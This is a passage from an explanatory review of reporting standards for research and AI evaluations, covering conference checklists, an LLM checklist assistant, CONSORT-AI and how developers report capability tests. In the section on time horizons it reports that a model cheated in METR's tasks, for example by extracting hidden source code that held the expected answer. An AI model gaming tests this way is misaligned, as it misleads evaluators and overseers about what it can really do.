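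Magnusson and colleagues also examined whether reporting had improved since the checklist was introduced. They compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that an earlier team had checked by hand, and found higher reporting on eight of ten items. The comparison has a serious weakness, because readers checked the 2018 papers but authors answered for the later ones. Suppose readers had found an item in 45% of the 2018 papers, and 60% of later authors claimed to report it. If only 71.5% of those claims were true, as reviewers found for code at NeurIPS, the real figure would be 43%, which is no improvement.

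Answers to the average item differed by at most 2.2 points across the four conferences, so reporting seems to have stopped improving after any initial gain. Magnusson and colleagues recommended that conferences publish the answers to make authors more accountable.

### Published checklists at EMNLP 2025

In 2025, EMNLP, one of those conferences, published the checklists of all its accepted papers. By then the form also covered ethics and effects on society. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used software to extract the answers from all 3,214 checklists. A manual check of 71 papers found three errors.

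Jinnath and Zhao conclude that many authors filled in the form carelessly, and some of their evidence is strong. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers (15.5%), the checklist answers contradicted each other. For example, some authors answered that they had used no data or code and then that they had documented it. (Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match these counts.) Authors also left blank 213 of the 2,074 explanations required for a "no" answer. These papers had passed review, and as far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the authors were aware that the conference would publish their answers.

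Other parts of the case are weaker. Jinnath and Zhao class 44.9% of the explanations as inadequate because they were blank or had no more than ten words. But one of their examples of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has only eight words, so it would count as inadequate. They also criticise checklists that cite the same few sections repeatedly, but ACL Rolling Review allows this, since one section can answer several questions.

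In their checklist answers, 53% of authors said that their paper did not discuss the potential risks of their work. These authors may have honestly reported an omission, which is part of what the checklist is for. The real share of papers without such a discussion may be higher, because some authors who answered "yes" cited a section that covers only technical limitations.

The closest design in medicine is Blanco, Biggane and Cobo's comparison of CONSORT checklists with published trials, which also checked whether the papers contained the relevant information. Jinnath and Zhao matched authors' references to the text of the cited sections but left that check to future work. Their study therefore shows how authors fill in the form but not how complete the papers are. It also includes no rejected papers, so it can't show whether better checklists were associated with acceptance.

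### A language model as checklist assistant

For NeurIPS 2024, organisers tried giving authors feedback before they submitted. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gave GPT-4 the paper and one checklist question at a time, with the author's answer and justification. GPT-4 assessed whether the answer fitted the paper and suggested improvements. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

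Authors volunteered after reading a blog post, and the tool received 234 submissions. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found the tool useful and more than 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist. Among the 52 respondents who described problems, the most common complaints were that the tool was inaccurate (20) or too strict (14).

The model typically generated four to six points on each question, or 60 to 90 per paper, and some were unnecessary. For a paper with no theory, its feedback confirmed that the question on proofs did not apply but still included advice to state the statistical assumptions. Blanco's requests at *BMJ Open* covered at most eight items, so an author could deal with all of them.

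The NeurIPS test was a pilot with a survey and no control group, much like the test of GoodReports in medicine. Most surveyed GoodReports users said they had changed their manuscript, but few of the manuscripts checked had gained any information. At NeurIPS, 35 respondents described specific changes they planned. Authors also ran 40 papers through the tool twice, and their checklist justifications were significantly longer the second time, but they may not have changed the papers themselves.

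Goldberg and colleagues also showed that authors could mislead the assistant. It gave higher scores after a language model rewrote the justifications, including invented ones. Since better wording could raise its scores, the assistant was not yet checking the justifications against the paper. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they need to be tested separately for this weakness.

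A randomised experiment would be practical, since NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process each year. Its 2026 experiment is about how reviewers use language models. The organisers could offer feedback to a random half of willing authors and have raters score the submitted papers without knowing who received it. The trial could include papers about AI evaluation, because the conference's track for papers on evaluations and datasets uses the same overall review process (NeurIPS, 2026).

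### CONSORT-AI

Medical trials of AI systems have their own reporting guideline, CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT published in 2020. It adds items that an ordinary trial doesn't need, such as which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how they handled poor-quality input data, what errors the system made, and whether others can access the system. A report of a trial of software that reads X-rays could satisfy the main CONSORT checklist without including any of these. Readers would not know whether the tested version is the one on sale, or what happens when an image is blurred.

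Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had six language models judge whether 41 randomized controlled trials reported each of 11 CONSORT-AI items. They compared the answers with ratings from an earlier review in *JAMA Network Open*. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the review on 86.5% of items, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%.

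These percentages measure how often a model's ratings agreed with people's, not how completely the trials were reported. If a trial reported three of the 11 items, and both the model and the people marked those three as present and the other eight as missing, agreement would be 100% but the trial's report would be 27% complete. The study therefore can't show how well researchers follow CONSORT-AI.

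The models had trouble rating some of the items that matter most for AI. For the item on which input data the trial included or excluded, average agreement was 48.8%, about what random guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. The models also did poorly on the items on the algorithm's version and the analysis of errors. Luo and colleagues call one of their measures recall, but their formula is the one usually called precision, so it doesn't count reported items that a model overlooked.

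People also found the items hard to rate. When Luo's team rated the trials themselves, their ratings and the earlier review's had a kappa of 0.65. The best model's agreement fell to 81.6% when the team used its own ratings as the standard. The team ran the models in April 2024, and newer models may do better.

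## How AI developers report capability and safety evaluations

AI developers publish their own model reports, usually alongside the model. The evaluations in these reports test what the model can do and how much harm it could cause. In two cases from 2026, an evaluation's result depended heavily on a detail that a report could easily leave out.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

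GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
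|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating runs are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. Tasks of that length are beyond its 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. In the real test, excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval under that rule is so wide.

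The missing detail here would be how runs were counted when the model broke the task's rules, and how many such runs there were. METR reported its counting rule and all three results, and warned that none was a robust measurement. Even with the counting rule, a reader can't tell how the model would have done without cheating, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

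### Two scores on the same benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

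The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
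| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores were also measured at different reasoning settings. When both harnesses used the same setting, their scores differed by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

The paragraph announcing the 99.9% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't name the harness, and many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW, a technology news site, had published the same comparison itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of keeping a model's reasoning and condensing its conversations. If these settings also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, it would be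 about 23% on the developer's settings, compared with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

Both scores are valid. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. A report therefore needs to state the harness, what the model could carry over between steps, and the reasoning effort. ARC Prize says it will publish and label both kinds of result from now on, but labels are easy to lose. In its own summary, ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but it mentions only in the body of the post that Astra was using the Provider Adapter.

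### Proposed standards for evaluation reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They cite CONSORT as a precedent and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories and covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks.

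| Category | Criteria | Example of what the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, and any change to the designer's method |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompts, tools and settings used to get the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Uncertainty and number of runs |
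| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or the reason for not having any |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Half a point requires a stated minimum, and a full point requires more detail. For example, a report gets half a point for including one test question with a sample answer, and a full point if it also says whether the question is typical. Not all 28 criteria can apply to one benchmark, since some are for human graders and others for automated ones.

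STREAM addresses some problems familiar from medicine. To discourage box-ticking, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they share them with an independent body that confirms in the report that it received them. Like CONSORT, the standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can score well.

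If STREAM applied to the two 2026 cases, its elicitation criterion would cover the choice of harness. The treatment of cheating would probably fall under the full-credit part of the scoring criterion, which requires any non-obvious detail that could meaningfully affect the result. If so, a report could earn half a point without explaining how it counted cheating.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) sets out a shorter list for AI agents, which take actions with tools over many steps, and it covers both cases explicitly. Its six items are:

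1. The exact model, with its settings and reasoning budget.
2. The harness, including prompts, memory, tools, retries and what context the model keeps.
3. The test environment, including network access and any effect on other people or live systems.
4. Separate counts of tasks attempted, technically completed, completed within the rules and verified by outsiders.
5. Repeated trials, costs, how often people intervened and how severe the failures were.
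6. An archive of the agent's actions, within limits set by privacy and security.

Readers would have learned from the second item which harness produced Astra's 99.9%. The fourth item separates GPT-5.6 Sol's honest successes from those it got by cheating.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a rollout card, which publishes the full record of each run, called a rollout, with the rule that turned those records into a score, so that anyone who disagrees with the rule can apply another. Masters, Liu and Albrecht examined 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating agents, and none showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the headline score.

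They also regraded saved model outputs under different rules, which changed scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. That maximum doesn't show how much a typical score depends on the grading rule, but the treatment of cheating runs is clearly one case of a common problem.

None of these works tests whether developers publish more complete reports after a standard appears. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two model reports with a late draft of STREAM, to see whether they applied it consistently. Masters and colleagues showed that saved runs allow new analyses.

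### Three model reports against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the benchmarks and settled disagreements in meetings with the third author. The companies then had a chance to comment.

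With partial credit, the best-reported benchmark in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria (55%), compared with 11 of 23 (48%) in the Claude report and 5 of 19 (26%) in the Gemini report. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve by adopting each other's practices. For example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

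No report met the other seven criteria. The missing information included example questions, full elicitation details and what evidence would have changed the conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out examples because of security concerns, and elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors.

The same virology test shows how omissions can mislead. The o3 report used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the test's designer, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The report named the version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a reader who saw two scores of 59% would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

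These scores probably overstate how complete model reports were in general, because Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed. All three authors also helped write STREAM, so a guideline's developers were again measuring adherence to it. The reports came out before STREAM, so they can serve only as a baseline. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed, but three reports published within a few months can't show a trend.

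### Company transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known series of scores, grades companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average of 41 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

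Changes in how the Foundation Model Transparency Index is compiled make its scores poor evidence that reporting of evaluations rose and then fell. In 2023, its team used only public information about ten companies. In 2024, companies had to submit reports, which could include unpublished information, and this accounted for much of the rise. In 2025, the team replaced many of the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges, and added companies including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

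Newcomers don't fully explain the fall, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). Some companies published less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The new indicators may have contributed to the other losses.

Only about nine of the 100 indicators concern evaluations. Others cover matters such as training data, water use and whistleblower protection, so a company can score badly overall while reporting its tests well. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluation results but revealed little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model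 worked out the answers or had already seen them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to score public documentation for 50 AI models and gave xAI about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 on the Index. The gap may reflect what each framework covers, since the Atlas gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while about a third of the Index's indicators cover the resources used to build a model. It may also reflect lenient automated scoring, a known problem with language models that audit trial reports.

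### Reporting across 635 benchmarks

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined existing databases of public evaluation results, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result came with the settings needed to repeat it. For ordinary tests, these were the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Tests of agents needed three more settings, including the harness.

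Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting. For agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had results. The developers' entries included an average of 0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties' entries.

The databases draw partly on public leaderboards, so a field may be blank even though the developer published the setting in a technical report. This may also affect the comparison between developers and outsiders, because outsiders often use standard software whose records are easy to import.

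The same caution applies to benchmark documentation. The median benchmark had three of the 28 required fields filled in, or 10.7%. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had matching records from the tool that supplies much of this information. The median benchmark therefore had no such record, and its original paper may contain many of the missing details.

Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 (52%) of 181 groups of results from several organisations, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. When reports omit evaluation settings, readers cannot easily tell whether such a difference came from the model, the harness or the scoring rule.

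### Who could enforce a standard

In medicine, reporting improved most clearly when editors or a specialist told authors before publication what was missing. An AI developer publishes its own report, so nobody outside the company can delay publication until the missing details are added.

The workload would be manageable. At the pace of Blanco's checks at *BMJ Open*, about 11 minutes per item, checking 20 STREAM criteria on each of four benchmarks would take about 15 hours per report. If the 13 companies in the Index each published four such reports a year, one person could check them all in about 750 hours, less than half a working year. The checker would also deal with the same few companies repeatedly, whereas journals deal with thousands of authors, most of whom they may never hear from again.

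The people who run benchmarks have some power over how scores are reported. ARC Prize controls the hidden games in its test and the leaderboard, so it can require a label next to every score on the leaderboard, but it can't make a developer repeat that label in a launch post.

Outside evaluators know the methods best, but they often depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This kind of control also limits STREAM's arrangement for sensitive details, because an independent body's confirmation is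 worth less if the developer can veto what that body publishes.

Public scores put some pressure on companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies each published new information on an average of 16.6 of the Index's indicators. But several important companies among the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted for the 2025 edition did not submit a report. Reuel and colleagues chose only to show readers which fields are blank, without grading developers.

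Governments could do more, because they can compel companies to disclose. Wan and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as recent laws on AI models. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations as a key part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher on the 2025 Index, but most of the difference was in information about how people may use the models, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

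A legal duty to publish could have the same weakness as a compulsory checklist if nobody compares the report with the requirements. Like the best journals, the authority receiving a report would need staff to check it against a list and the power to demand what is missing. It would also need to see evidence from the developer's records, because a complete report can still be wrong.

AI reporting also moves faster than journal publishing. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later. A request for missing detail that took as long as an ordinary journal revision could arrive after the next model's release, but the developer would soon be writing another report and could include the detail there.

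The developer could add the detail to the old report only if it had kept the records of its runs. Masters and colleagues argue that unsaved runs of AI agents are in practice lost, because repeating them means rebuilding the original setup and paying for the runs again. Testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 for each combination of harness and reasoning setting.
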